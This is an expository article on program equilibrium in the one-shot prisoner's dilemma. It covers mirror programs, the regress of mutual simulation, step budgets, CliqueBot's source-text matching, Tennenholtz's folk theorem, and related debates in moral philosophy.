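# Cooperation between decision procedures that must halt while depending on each other

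## Games played by programs, and the requirement to halt

In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program reads the other programs' source code and then outputs its player's action. Game theorists study these games because some outcomes, especially cooperation, are stable in them but not in games where players choose their actions directly. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) suggest that program games could model things such as smart contracts, institutions with transparent rules, and AI agents that can read one another's code.

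If each program's answer depends on what the other will answer, the two computations may never finish, and then neither player acts. The programs must therefore stop after finitely many steps with a definite answer, while still cooperating in a situation where ordinary play ends in defection.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The game is nearly always the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without seeing the other's choice. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, used the following payoffs, with the row player's payoff first in each cell. "Standard payoffs" refers to this table from here on.

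| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays C | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Row plays D | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is one unit better in either case, so Row does not need to guess what Column will do, and Column can reason the same way. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, although each would have got 2 if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing their own choice alone. Howard notes that playing the game a fixed, known number of times does not help, because every equilibrium of the repeated game still has both players defecting in every round.

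Howard took an old argument for cooperating from the game theorist Anatol Rapoport. If both players are perfectly rational and in exactly the same position, they will reach the same decision, so the real choice is between 2 each and 1 each, and both should cooperate. Howard found this argument strange and did not want to get into free will and backwards causation to assess it. He instead proposed a model in which programs replace the players, and one player's knowledge that the other is rational is replaced by something much more concrete, access to the other's program.

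### Choosing a program instead of an action

With two players, a program game runs as follows.

1. Player 1 submits a program p₁ and player 2 submits a program p₂, neither having seen the other's submission.
2. A computer runs p₁ with the text of p₂ as input, which yields an action a₁. It runs p₂ with the text of p₁ as input, which yields an action a₂.
3. The players play a₁ and a₂ and receive the payoffs in the table.

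Each program receives the other's text but not its output, so it must work out anything it learns about the other's behaviour from that text. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) traces the idea to John von Neumann's 1945 draft on computer design, in which a program is both a list of instructions for a machine and a file that a program can read.

A program may do anything with the text it receives. CooperateBot and DefectBot ignore it and always play C and D, respectively. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld, who has written several papers on these games, gives Filan the deliberately pointless example of a program that cooperates if the fifth character of the opponent's code is an "a". More usefully, a program can simulate the opponent, which means running the opponent's program on a chosen input and reading the output.

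The argument for defection holds the other player's action fixed and compares Row's two actions against it. In the program game, a player can hold only the other's *program* fixed, and that program's action may depend on the program it reads. For example, CliqueBot cooperates exactly when the opponent's source text equals its own. Against CliqueBot, a player who submits DefectBot gets 1, and a player who submits CliqueBot gets 2. Given CliqueBot's cooperative output, an output of D would still have given the player 3, but any program that outputs D against CliqueBot has a different source text, so CliqueBot does not cooperate with it.

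A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which players choose programs, so no player can gain by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs. Two copies of DefectBot are a program equilibrium, since no program can earn more than 1 against DefectBot. Mutual defection is therefore still an equilibrium in the new game, and the question is whether there are also cooperative equilibria.

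Several people arrived at this setting separately. The economist R. Preston McAfee described it in an unpublished 1984 paper. Howard published it in 1988, crediting the game theorist Ken Binmore with the suggestion that players might read each other's algorithms. He learned of McAfee's work only as his article was going to press, and his closing note acknowledges that McAfee had reached the result independently. Ariel Rubinstein gave the setting a section of his 1998 book *Modeling Bounded Rationality*. Tennenholtz supplied the name and a formal definition in 2004. Credit for the concept varies, and van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011) give it to Howard in *Program equilibrium*.

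### How a program can refer to its own text

CliqueBot needs its own text to compare with the opponent's. A program that simulates the opponent usually needs its own text too, because it must give that text to the opponent's program to find out how the opponent acts against it. But a program cannot simply contain a complete quoted copy of itself, because that copy would have to contain another copy, and so on without end.

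Tennenholtz avoids the problem by building a term, MY PROGRAM, into his programming language. The term stands for the text of whichever program it occurs in, and the computer supplies that text.

Howard shows that no such help is necessary. He divides the text into instructions and a copy of those instructions in quotation marks. The instructions are to check that the opponent's text consists of the quoted passage followed by the same passage in quotation marks. The program uses its one quotation as the pattern for both parts of the opponent's text, which avoids the regress. Howard's appendix implements this in BASIC, with eighteen lines of instructions followed by the same eighteen lines stored as data and an end marker. The program goes through its stored lines twice, comparing them first with the opponent's instructions and then with the opponent's data.

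The trick is quite general, because the recursion theorem, which Stephen Kleene proved in 1938, implies that any program that needs its own text as an extra input has an equivalent that reconstructs the text. A designer can therefore assume without loss of generality that programs know their own source when computing time doesn't affect payoffs. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) studies a version of the game where computing time reduces a player's payoff. It gives each program its own code as an input and leaves open whether Kleene's theorem could make that input unnecessary.

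### What counts as an answer

A player who hands a decision to a program needs the program's text to be finite, since otherwise nobody could submit or read it. The program must also stop after finitely many steps and output one definite action, C or D. That action may be chosen at random. In Tennenholtz's language, the instruction DO(x, y) makes the computer pick C with probability x and D with probability y, and the player then plays the action picked.

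A program halts if it stops after finitely many steps and outputs an action. People use "halt" for three properties of different strength, and it matters a good deal which of them a design has.

A program always halts if it outputs an action no matter what text it receives. CooperateBot always halts. CliqueBot does too, because comparing two finite texts takes finite time.

A program halts against a given opponent if it outputs an action when it receives that opponent's text. A program that simulates its opponent and copies the result halts against DefectBot, but it may not halt against an opponent built the same way. Howard pointed out that if each program runs the other to find out what it will do, both compute indefinitely.

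A program almost surely halts if it halts with probability 1, even if there is no fixed upper limit on the number of steps. For example, a program might toss a fair coin until it lands heads and then cooperate. The chance that it is still tossing after n tosses is 1/2ⁿ, which is under one in a thousand after ten tosses. On average it needs two tosses. An endless run of tails is conceivable but has probability zero. Whether almost-sure halting is good enough is partly a matter of taste. Such a program cannot guarantee that a player will meet a hard deadline, though the risk of missing a generous one is tiny.

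### Why a program cannot screen its opponents

Before a program tries to work out what its opponent will do, it cannot, in general, check whether the opponent will ever answer and defect if it will not. Alan Turing proved in 1936, in his result on what is now called the halting problem, that no program can take an arbitrary program and input, always stop, and always correctly determine whether that program stops on that input.

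The proof applies to the program game. Suppose a screen S takes the texts of two programs, q and p, always halts, and correctly outputs "halts" or "runs forever" according to what q does on receiving p. An opponent can then submit a program q that, on receiving p, reconstructs its own text by the method above and runs S on q and p. If S outputs "halts", q enters an endless loop. If S outputs "runs forever", q cooperates immediately. S is wrong about q in both cases, so no such screen exists.

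The argument rules out a screen that never errs, but a screen that errs in only one direction is easy to write. A program could reject every opponent whose text contains a loop or a call to another program. This excludes all the opponents that run forever, but also many that would have answered. Alternatively, a program could run the opponent and wait, which identifies every opponent that answers but leaves the program waiting forever on one that does not.

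Requiring every program to halt does not remove the problem, because a version of the same argument applies to actions. Let R be a predictor that always halts and outputs the action q will take against p. An opponent can submit a q that runs R on itself and then plays the other action. This q always halts, because R does, and R is wrong about it. Howard similarly held that, in a tournament where programs may run as long as they like provided they halt, for any program there would be another that could predict its moves, but no program would be superior to all the rest. The general result is Rice's theorem, which states that no always-halting procedure can decide any non-trivial question about what programs compute. Cooper and colleagues encounter this limit when they want to determine whether a program's output depends on certain private random numbers. They instead check whether the program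 reads those numbers at all, which is a cruder test but one that a machine can perform as the program runs.

These results concern procedures that must be right about every possible opponent, but a cooperative equilibrium requires much less. With the standard payoffs, a program only has to recognise the partner it is meant to cooperate with. It can defect against any other program, even one that would have cooperated. A player who deviates and meets defection gets at most 1, which is less than the 2 from mutual cooperation.

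### Payoffs when no answer comes

The payoff table has four cells, and none of them covers a program that never halts. Until payoffs are defined for that case, the condition that no player gains by submitting a different program has no clear meaning, because the different program might run forever.

Tennenholtz ensures that programs halt by restricting the language they are written in. It has assignments, comparisons, IF–THEN–ELSE branches and the instruction DO, but no loops. Anyone can verify that a program halts by checking that every branch of its text leads to a DO. A player who submits an ill-formed program receives a payoff worse than any in the game, so no player has a reason to submit one. For richer languages, Tennenholtz requires only that each program reach a DO, and so halt, whatever the other programs are. Fortnow reads the ban on loops as a guard against infinite regress, in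 which each program simulates the other without end. The ban prevents this regress, but the language is limited. A program can compare the opponent's text with another text but has no instruction for running it.

Cooper and colleagues instead start with no restrictions on the permitted programs. If the submitted programs almost surely halt against each other, the payoffs are the expected payoffs of the resulting actions; otherwise, they are undefined. A program counts as a best response if both it and the opponent almost surely halt, and it does at least as well as every alternative that also meets this condition.

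On its own, this convention allows some odd equilibria. Suppose player 1 submits a program that defects if the opponent's text is exactly that of CooperateBot and runs forever against every other text, and player 2 submits CooperateBot. Player 1 gets 3 and cannot do better. Player 2 gets 0, but any other program player 2 submitted would lead to no answer and so be left out of the comparison, which makes CooperateBot a best response by default. The pair therefore meets the definition of a program equilibrium, even though player 2 could secure 1 in the ordinary game by defecting. Cooper and colleagues recognize this problem, and when they consider programs in general they add restrictions that prevent a program from strategically failing to halt. The designs they propose already satisfy those restrictions.

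Other ways to fill the gap include Howard's suggested time limit and Fortnow's rule that a program that never halts earns nothing. The choice affects what a proof of equilibrium must contain. Every program in Tennenholtz's language halts, so the proof need only compare payoffs. If programs can run one another, the designer must separately show which opponents a program halts against before it makes sense to ask whether anyone gains by deviating.

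## Running the opponent's program, without a limit and with a fixed one

The most direct way to make one program's action depend on another's is to run the other program and copy what it does. The mirror program does exactly this. It runs the opponent's program with the mirror program's own text as input, then outputs whatever action comes back. If P(Q) stands for the action that program P outputs on receiving the text of program Q, the definition is

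Mirror(Opp) = Opp(Mirror).

This works well against simple opponents. The mirror program cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot. It also defects against CliqueBot, which defects against any text but its own. If the opponent always gives the same output on the same input, the simulated action is the one the opponent really takes, so the two actions always match. The mirror program is therefore unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates while such an opponent defects. The other player can get a payoff of only 2 or 1, and gets 2 by submitting a program that cooperates.

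Randomising does not help the opponent either. Suppose it cooperates with probability p, independently in the simulation and in the real game. With the standard payoffs, its expected payoff is 2p² + 3p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + p, which is largest when p = 1.

When both players submit the mirror program, the first run needs the value of Mirror(Mirror) before it can output an action, so it starts a second run of the program on its own text. The second run needs the same value and starts a third. Each run waits for the one inside it, so none ever returns an action. On a physical machine, the nested runs would eventually fill the memory and crash.

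The definition has two solutions, C and D, because it requires only that the missing output x satisfy x = x. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry describes the same situation for two players who each adopt the strategy "imitate the other player": there are two ways to satisfy both strategies and no way to determine which one the players would adopt. (If one player imitates and the other does the opposite, there is no way to satisfy both.) The computation doesn't select either solution, because it just carries out one call after another without solving the equation.

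One patch is to have the program cooperate if the opponent's text equals its own, and mirror otherwise. Two identical patched programs halt and cooperate, and no deviation that halts earns more than 2 against the patched program. But if one player's version has an extra space, the check fails on both sides and the programs again run each other without end. CliqueBot would halt and defect in that case.

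### When only one side simulates

The regress occurs only if each program runs the other. If the opponent's program never runs the mirror program, its output is fixed, so the mirror program can find that output and in effect move second.

Howard imagined a tournament of this kind, in which "superior" programs run on a fast computer and "inferior" ones on a slow computer. A superior program always has time to work out how an inferior one will play against it, and it plays the same. Howard called this strategy TAT-FOR-TAT. (His MIRROR is a different program, which compares texts and is now known as CliqueBot.) The author of an inferior program knows the superior program's text, so the inferior program can store a copy, cooperate with opponents that match it and with its own twins, and defect against everything else. If several people write inferior programs like this, each type cooperates with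 the superior program but not with the other inferior types, so the superior program does best. Howard has to assume that the superior program recognises its own copies, because otherwise two superior programs would be in the same position as two mirror programs.

Moving second does not by itself secure cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites David Hume's example of two farmers whose corn ripens on successive days. The farmer whose corn ripens first would have no selfish reason to return help once he had received it. The other farmer foresees this and doesn't help, so both lose their harvests. The mirror program avoids this outcome because its text commits it to copying, and the other side can read the text before acting.

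A player has reason to submit the mirror program only if the opponent rewards mirroring specifically. Against an opponent that cooperates no matter what, DefectBot earns 3 and the mirror program only 2. Nigel Howard, a different Howard, studied strategies of this sort in a strict hierarchy of games, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. At the bottom level, both players choose C or D. At the second, one player chooses a rule for responding to the other's action. At the third, the other player chooses a rule for responding to those rules. A rule can refer only to choices from lower levels, so there is no regress. The third level has an equilibrium in which one player imitates and the other cooperates with imitation but defects against every other rule, so both cooperate.

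This equilibrium carries over to programs. Let K be the program that cooperates exactly when the opponent's text is that of the mirror program. When K plays the mirror program, both programs halt and both players get 2. If a player replaces the mirror program with any other program, K defects and that player gets at most 1. If a player replaces K with another program that halts against the mirror program, that player gets at most 2. K and the mirror program therefore form a cooperative program equilibrium in which the mirror program simulates its opponent.

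To cooperate this way, the two players must take different roles. If both submit the mirror program, neither gets an answer. If both submit K, each finds a text that is not the mirror program's, and both defect. Nothing in the game settles the encyclopedia's question of who would choose to imitate and who would choose the other role, so two players in identical positions need a program that works against its own copy.

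### A fixed depth

One way to stop the regress is to limit how many simulations can be nested inside one another. Let M₀ be CooperateBot, and for every n from 1 upwards define

Mₙ(Opp) = Opp(Mₙ₋₁).

Mₙ copies the action that the opponent would take against Mₙ₋₁, the same program with one fewer level. The results below are calculated directly from this definition and the standard payoffs, and are not theorems from the literature.

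Two copies of M₂ produce this chain:

M₂(M₂) = M₂(M₁) = M₁(M₁) = M₁(M₀) = M₀(M₀) = C.

For any depths n and m, at each step the input program becomes the one that runs, and the other program goes down one level. The sum of the two depths falls by one at every step, so the chain must end, and it can end only when M₀ runs and outputs C. Any two of these programs therefore halt and cooperate, even if their depths differ. Mₙ also halts and cooperates with the unlimited mirror program, because a limit on one side is enough to end the chain.

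Despite this, two copies of Mₙ are not an equilibrium. Mₙ simulates the opponent against Mₙ₋₁, but in the real game the opponent faces Mₙ, and a program can respond differently to the two texts. For example, one player could switch to a program that defects if it receives the text of Mₙ and cooperates on every other text. Mₙ simulates this program against Mₙ₋₁, gets C, and cooperates, but the program receives Mₙ in the real game and defects. The player who switched gets 3 instead of 2, and the player who submitted Mₙ gets 0.

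A deviating program can do the same thing by simulation alone, so banning text comparison would not prevent it. Let X₀ be DefectBot and let Xₘ(Opp) = Opp(Xₘ₋₁). This is the original design with a defector at the bottom instead of a cooperator. When Xₘ plays Mₙ, the outcome depends only on which depth, m or n, is larger.

| Depths | Mₙ plays | Xₘ plays | Payoffs to Mₙ and Xₘ |
|---|---|---|---|
| m smaller than n | D | D | 1, 1 |
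| m equal to n | C | D | 0, 3 |
| m larger than n | C | C | 2, 2 |

For depth 1, M₁(X₁) = X₁(M₀) = M₀(X₀) = C, while X₁(M₁) = M₁(X₀) = X₀(M₀) = D. The deviation works only if the depths match exactly, but matching them is easy. Under the definition of equilibrium, a deviating player can respond to the program the other player submitted, which contains the depth.

Any program that copies what the opponent does against a fixed text R, where R is not the program's own text, has the same weakness. An opponent that cooperates on receiving R and defects on receiving the program's real text will always exploit it. Using the program's own text as R is the only way to prevent this, but it produces the mirror program and its regress.

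Cooperation unravels for a similar reason in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both players defect there. In the round before, both know the other will defect next whatever they do now, so they defect then too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. In the depth-limited design, Mₙ responds to how the opponent treats Mₙ₋₁, which responds to how the opponent treats Mₙ₋₂, and so on. Only Mₙ₊₁ would respond to how the opponent treats Mₙ, and Mₙ₊₁ is not in the game, so a defection against Mₙ goes unpunished, just like one in the last round.

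Making the simulation depth n very large does not help the way adding rounds to a repeated game does. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, cooperating in all but the last few rounds of a long repeated game is an approximate equilibrium, because a player can gain only a little by changing strategy. In the program game, only the real round affects the payoff, so defecting in it gains one full unit whether n is 1 or a million.

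The encyclopedia also discusses an observation, which it traces to Gregory Kavka in 1983, that the players only need to share knowledge of some upper limit on the number of rounds, even if they don't know which round is the last. A shopkeeper who makes at most one sale a second and will live less than a thousand years cannot make more than about 10¹² sales to one customer, and in principle the backward argument could start from there. The standard way out is to let the game continue after each round with some fixed probability, so that there is no upper limit. Simulations can stop at random in the same way, and in some later designs they do.

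### A step budget with a default action

The program can instead limit computing time by simulating the opponent against the program's own text for at most N steps. If the simulation outputs an action in that time, the program copies it. Otherwise it plays a default action chosen in advance, which is defection in a version Howard suggested. The time limit removes the mismatch that made Mₙ fail, because the simulated opponent now receives the program's real text.

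A run that simulates another run to its end takes longer than the run it simulates. Two programs with fixed budgets therefore cannot both simulate each other to the end, since each run would have to be longer than the other. If the programs are identical, neither simulation finishes, and both programs exhaust their budgets and play the default action. If one program has a much larger budget, it may have time to simulate the other until that one runs out and plays its default, and then copy that action. In both cases the default determines the outcome, and the simulation only adds running time.

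If the default is defection, two copies of the program defect and get 1 each, as in ordinary play. This isn't an equilibrium, provided N is large enough to simulate something as simple as CooperateBot. If one player switched to CooperateBot, the other player's program would finish simulating it within the budget and copy its cooperation, and both would get 2.

The budgeted program copies the action of an opponent that answers in time and defects by default against one that answers late, so no opponent that always acts the same way on the same input can exploit it. It can also replace the mirror program in the equilibrium with K, if K checks for the budgeted program's text instead and can finish the comparison in time. With the budget, mutual defection takes the place of the mirror program's endless run.

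If the default is cooperation, two copies cooperate and get 2 each. But a player can instead submit a program that counts past N and then defects. The simulation runs out of steps before it reaches the defection, so the budgeted program cooperates by default and the deviating player gets 3. This deviation is even easier to write than the one against Mₙ, because the player needs only an upper limit on the budget.

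A random default doesn't help. If each copy independently cooperates with probability q when its budget runs out, each player expects 1 + q. A player who switches to the time-wasting defector expects 3q + (1 − q), or 1 + 2q, which is higher whenever q is above zero. When q is zero, the default is defection, and a player gains by switching to CooperateBot instead. So with the standard payoffs, no default action makes two copies of this design an equilibrium.

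A larger budget lets a program predict more opponents, but it does not change the outcome when a program is paired with its own copy, because the two always have the same budget.

### The same circle in moral philosophy

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier argues that someone about to face a prisoner's dilemma does better by first becoming disposed to cooperate with those who share that disposition. Others who can see the disposition will cooperate, and habitual defectors gain nothing because they lack it. He calls such a conditional cooperator a constrained maximiser, whereas a straightforward maximiser takes whichever action benefits them more at the time.

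Macintosh's *Co-operative Solutions to the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1991) describes what the philosopher Richmond Campbell had called the circularity problem. If each agent is disposed to cooperate if and only if the other is disposed to cooperate, then neither is yet disposed to cooperate, and "nothing will ever trigger Co-operation". *No Place to Hide* (1996) discusses Campbell's and Peter Danielson's solutions to what it calls Gauthier's coherence problem, and cites Campbell's 1988 study of Gauthier's book and a 1991 essay by Holly Smith. The circularity problem restates the mirror program's equation. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent with the two dispositions, and nothing in the dispositions selects one of them.

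The circularity objection differs from the better-known one about compliance. Macintosh argues that once the other agent has chosen, an agent no longer benefits from having the cooperative disposition, so by Gauthier's own standard a rational agent should drop it and defect. Macintosh thinks an irrevocable disposition would only force the agent to cooperate, without making the choice rational. The compliance problem hardly arises in a program game, because the player submits a program once and the computer runs it. The circularity objection still applies, because it concerns whether the disposition picks out an action at all.

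Danielson (1992), in *Artificial Morality*, built the agents and entered them in tournaments of the prisoner's dilemma and other games. Philipps (1994), in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*, reports that they were PROLOG programs that could recognise one another's strategies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is unclear how a program that implements Gauthier's rule as stated would move against itself, or whether it would move at all. Danielson constructed an approximation of the rule that cooperates with itself and with unconditional cooperators, and defects against unconditional defectors.

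This partly answers the objection by showing that a program can act much as a constrained maximiser should and still halt against its twin. However, Danielson's program does not produce an answer against every opponent, and neither do other implementations of the rule. The evidence for Danielson's program is its good score against familiar strategies, which is weaker than a proof that no other program would do better.

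Danielson also thought that Gauthier's rule was too generous. Why cooperate with someone who would cooperate anyway? His "reciprocal cooperator" cooperates only with those whose cooperation depends on its own, and it exploits unconditional cooperators. With the standard payoffs it gets 3 from them, where the constrained maximiser gets 2. Philipps gives the example of a merchant who charges a fair price only if the buyer bargains for it. Gauthier replied that this cooperator is a moral monster. Danielson's answer was evolutionary: unconditional cooperators are the prey of straightforward maximisers, so people who support the first group indirectly sustain the second. Philipps was not persuaded, and compared the policy to killing the rabbits in a field in order to starve the foxes. (Macintosh, oddly, reads Gauthier's own disposition as already permitting the exploitation of unconditional cooperators,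 so the accounts disagree about what the original rule was.)

Macintosh's solution changes what the agent's cooperation depends on by giving the agent a new ranking of preferences. The first is to defect against anyone it knows has defected or is likely to defect, and against anyone who cooperates or defects unconditionally. The second is for mutual cooperation. The third is to cooperate only with those who are disposed to choose as if they had the first two preferences in that order, and whom the agent does not expect to defect. The test in the third preference refers only to the first two, so it doesn't refer to itself.

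The circle is not completely broken, because the agent must still consider whether the other is likely to defect. A program that tried to settle this by simulation would be back in the regress. Macintosh's agent avoids the regress by accepting a partner with the right preferences unless there is reason to expect defection, which in effect makes cooperation the default. The test of preferences protects this default from the time-wasting defector, since the agent cooperates only after checking the other's basis for choosing. For a program, that basis is its text, which another program can inspect without running it.

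## Programs that compare source text

The regress starts when each program runs the other. A program can avoid it by reading its opponent's source text instead of running it, as CliqueBot does with a single comparison.

    CliqueBot(opponent_text):
        if opponent_text = my_text:
            output C
        else:
            output D

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) use the name CliqueBot for a program that cooperates only with programs identical to itself, because those programs form a "clique". *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) uses the name IsMeBot.

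CliqueBot always halts. If its own text has L characters, it needs at most L + 1 comparisons, the last to check that the opponent's text ends in the same place. It never runs the opponent's program, so an opponent that would run forever cannot delay it. CliqueBot is also unexploitable, since it cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, which cooperates in return.

### Why two copies are an equilibrium

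If Column submits CliqueBot, Row gets 2 by submitting it too. Column's program defects against any other text, so Row would then get 1 by defecting, 0 by cooperating, and something in between by randomising. Neither player can gain by deviating, since the same holds for Column, so the two copies are a program equilibrium.

The proof requires only that each player's payoff be lower under mutual defection than under mutual cooperation. Raising the lone defector's payoff from 3 to a million would not break the equilibrium, because CliqueBot never cooperates with a player who deviates.

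Howard worked out how CliqueBot would do in a tournament where every entrant plays every other entrant once. With five CliqueBots and five DefectBots, each CliqueBot scores 2 against each of the other four CliqueBots and 1 against each of the five DefectBots, for a total of 13. Each DefectBot scores 9. A single CliqueBot among DefectBots scores the same as they do, and if there are two CliqueBots, each outscores the DefectBots.

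### Tennenholtz's folk theorem

In a repeated game, players can punish a defection in later rounds. Tennenholtz showed that programs can punish a defection within a single game by comparing their source texts, in any game with finitely many players and actions.

A player's threat point is the lowest payoff the others can hold that player to when the player responds as well as possible. With the standard payoffs, the best response to a player who cooperates with probability q is to defect, which pays 1 + 2q. This is lowest when q is zero, so the threat point is 1. A set of payoffs, one for each player, is feasible if the players can produce it by independently picking actions at random, with probabilities of their choice. Tennenholtz's folk theorem states that the payoffs of program equilibria are exactly the feasible payoffs that give every player at least their threat point.

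To reach such payoffs, all the players submit the same program text. It lists the agreed strategy for each player and, for each player i, the strategies the others can use to hold i to the threat point. Player j's copy works as follows.

1. It compares every other player's text with its own.
2. If player i's text differs, it plays j's part in punishing i and stops.
3. If all the texts match, it plays j's part of the agreed profile.

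Each copy can look up which player it is acting for, so identical texts can produce different actions. The program always halts, like every program in Tennenholtz's language. A player who deviates alone gets at most the threat point, which is no more than the agreed payoff. If several players deviate, the copies punish the lowest-numbered deviator, but an equilibrium only has to deter one player at a time. Conversely, no program equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma gives any player less than 1, because that player could guarantee at least 1 by switching to DefectBot.

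The word "independently" restricts the theorem. Suppose two friends choose between two concerts, with payoffs of 2 and 1 if both attend the first, 1 and 2 if both attend the second, and nothing if they attend different ones. A shared coin toss would give them 1.5 each on average. Independent tosses cannot, because the friends would sometimes end up at different concerts. Tennenholtz leaves mixtures of programs for further study.

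With the standard payoffs, the restriction does not shrink the set of expected payoffs the players can reach. If Row cooperates with probability p and Column with probability q, Row's expected payoff is 1 − p + 2q and Column's is 1 − q + 2p. By varying p and q, the players can reach every weighted average of the payoff pairs in the table's four cells.

### An unequal agreement

The agreed profile need not treat the players alike. In the following text, Row always cooperates and Column cooperates 60% of the time.

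    if opponent_text ≠ my_text:
        output D
    else if I am acting for Row:
        output C
    else:
        output C with probability 0.6, D with probability 0.4

If both players submit it, their expected payoffs are

Row: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2

Column: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4.

Both payoffs are above 1, the most that either player can get by submitting a different text, so this is a program equilibrium. Row would prefer 2 but cannot get it by changing only its own text. Column would prefer to defect every time and get 3, but a text that does so would not match Row's, so Column would get at most 1.

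Row's payoff is twice Column's probability of cooperating, so the arrangement holds as long as Column cooperates at least half the time. The theorem therefore allows a range of equilibria and does not select one, so the players may choose different ones. If Row submits the equal text and Column submits the unequal one, the texts differ and both players get 1.

### One extra space

CliqueBot's test is far stricter than cooperation requires. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld gives two examples of differences that would make both programs defect. One player's text might contain an extra space, or one player might write "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" while the other writes "if the programs are different, defect, else cooperate". *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem* adds the case of one program written in C++ and another in Python.

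Howard had already seen the problem in 1988. If someone inserted spaces in one line of his BASIC program and in the stored copy of that line, the new program would recognise itself but not the original. The population would split into nearly identical types, each cooperating only with its own members, which Howard thought was "scarcely unknown in the real world". Barasz and colleagues compare such a population to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques".

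Programs with different texts defect against each other, so nobody is exploited, but the loss is large. If k versions are equally common and players meet at random, two players have matching texts with probability 1/k, and each has an expected payoff of 1 + 1/k. With ten versions that is 1.1, barely better than the 1 each would get if everyone had submitted DefectBot.

Two CliqueBots with different source text are not in equilibrium, since either player would gain by switching to the other's text. But neither player sees the mismatch before submitting, and if both learned of it and switched, their programs would still differ.

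### Testing for the same behaviour

The obvious fix is to cooperate with any program that behaves the same way, even if its source text differs. Van der Hoek and colleagues describe a version that compares the two programs' meanings instead of their texts, but call it unrealistic. Rice's theorem implies that no general method can decide whether two programs behave the same way.

Suppose a test T always halted and correctly determined whether an opponent behaves like CliqueBot on every input. For any program M, we can write an opponent Q that runs M to the end and then does whatever CliqueBot would do. Q behaves exactly like CliqueBot if M halts, and never answers if M runs forever. Running T on Q would therefore determine whether M halts, which would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

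Filan raises a further difficulty about the reversed if-clause. The two versions behave differently when given CliqueBot's text. CliqueBot cooperates and the reversed program defects, so even a perfect test of behaviour would report a difference. Replacing the text comparison in both programs with the perfect test does not help either. If the two new programs behave alike, each accepts the other, and if they behave differently, each rejects the other. Both cases are consistent, so the definition has two solutions and does not determine which one holds, as with two mirror programs.

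### What partial tests achieve

A program can still use a test that recognises only some equivalent programs. The equilibrium holds if every program that passes the test cooperates in return, because a player gets 2 if their program passes and at most 1 if it fails.

The simplest such test deletes meaningless spaces from both texts before comparing them. Howard proposed a more ambitious program that finds the subroutine its opponent uses for the prisoner's dilemma and compares only that subroutine with its own. Two programs could then differ in everything else and still cooperate. This requires some convention for how programs are laid out, because which subroutine an arbitrary program will use is again a question about its behaviour. Without the convention, an opponent could include the right subroutine but never call it.

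A program can also store a list of source texts it will cooperate with. Barasz and colleagues point out that the programmer must list only programs that would cooperate back, so all the reasoning about which programs to trust happens before the game, outside the program. They consider this a workaround that leaves the underlying problem unsolved.

Nakayama's *Mutual Cooperation and Unilateral Altruism in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* replaces the list with a rule that covers infinitely many texts. Mechanically adding redundant instructions to a program produces descendants that behave the same way. Two programs are kin if they share an ancestor. A computer can always decide whether two programs are kin, because Nakayama numbers all programs and requires an ancestor's number to be no larger than its descendant's, which leaves finitely many possible ancestors to check. A kin-recognition player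 cooperates with its kin and defects against every other program. All its kin are kin-recognition players too, so they all cooperate with one another, and any program outside the family gets at most the mutual-defection payoff against them.

The family cannot include every program that behaves as its members do, because a computer can decide membership of the family but not sameness of behaviour. Some program z outside the family therefore behaves exactly like its members. It cooperates with every member, but they defect against it because it is not in the family. With the standard payoffs, z gets 0 and the family member gets 3. z also defects against its own copy, because the copy is outside the family too. So two programs that behave identically on every input can receive very different payoffs, because their opponents read their source text.

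Separate families also defect against each other. No program can recognise all kin-recognition players from all families. A program that first runs M and then follows the kin rule for its own text is a kin-recognition player only if M halts, so recognising all such players would again solve the halting problem. Nakayama reaches the same conclusion by citing Rice's theorem, but the theorem does not quite apply. It covers only properties that depend on behaviour alone, and z behaves like a kin-recognition player without being one.

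Van der Hoek and colleagues restrict the language instead. Their programs are decision trees whose conditions refer to the other players' actions, such as "cooperate if the other player cooperates". This restriction makes it possible to check the outcomes. Mutual cooperation is a consistent outcome even if two players phrase this condition differently. But mutual defection is also consistent, which brings back the mirror program's problem of selecting an outcome, and some pairs of conditions have no consistent outcome. Programs that search for a proof of the opponent's cooperation avoid CliqueBot's fragility in a different way.

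### Agreeing on a text beforehand

The fragility matters much less if the players can talk first. Oesterheld accepts that in some cases one player can tell the other which program to submit. The agreement needs no enforcement, because neither player gains by submitting a different text.

This works best for a short program that plays one game. Oesterheld doubts that it would work when people write their programs independently, perhaps years apart, or when the programs do much more than play the prisoner's dilemma. Cooper and colleagues imagine the second version of CliqueBot coming from a different community, so its author may never have had a chance to talk with the first version's author. Even players who talk have to settle on one of the many texts that the folk theorem allows, and they may want different ones. A later correction to one player's copy would undo the agreement unless the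 other player made the same correction.

These limits have motivated most later designs, but CliqueBot's method is still more general. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) observes that none of the more robust approaches it surveys is enough to prove Tennenholtz's theorem for games with any number of players.

### CliqueBot and superrationality

Rapoport argued that identical reasoners should cooperate, and two identical programs that cooperate look like an example of this. Douglas Hofstadter later called Rapoport's reasoning superrationality. Howard thought his model made the argument "completely clear" and called its solution very reminiscent of Rapoport's.

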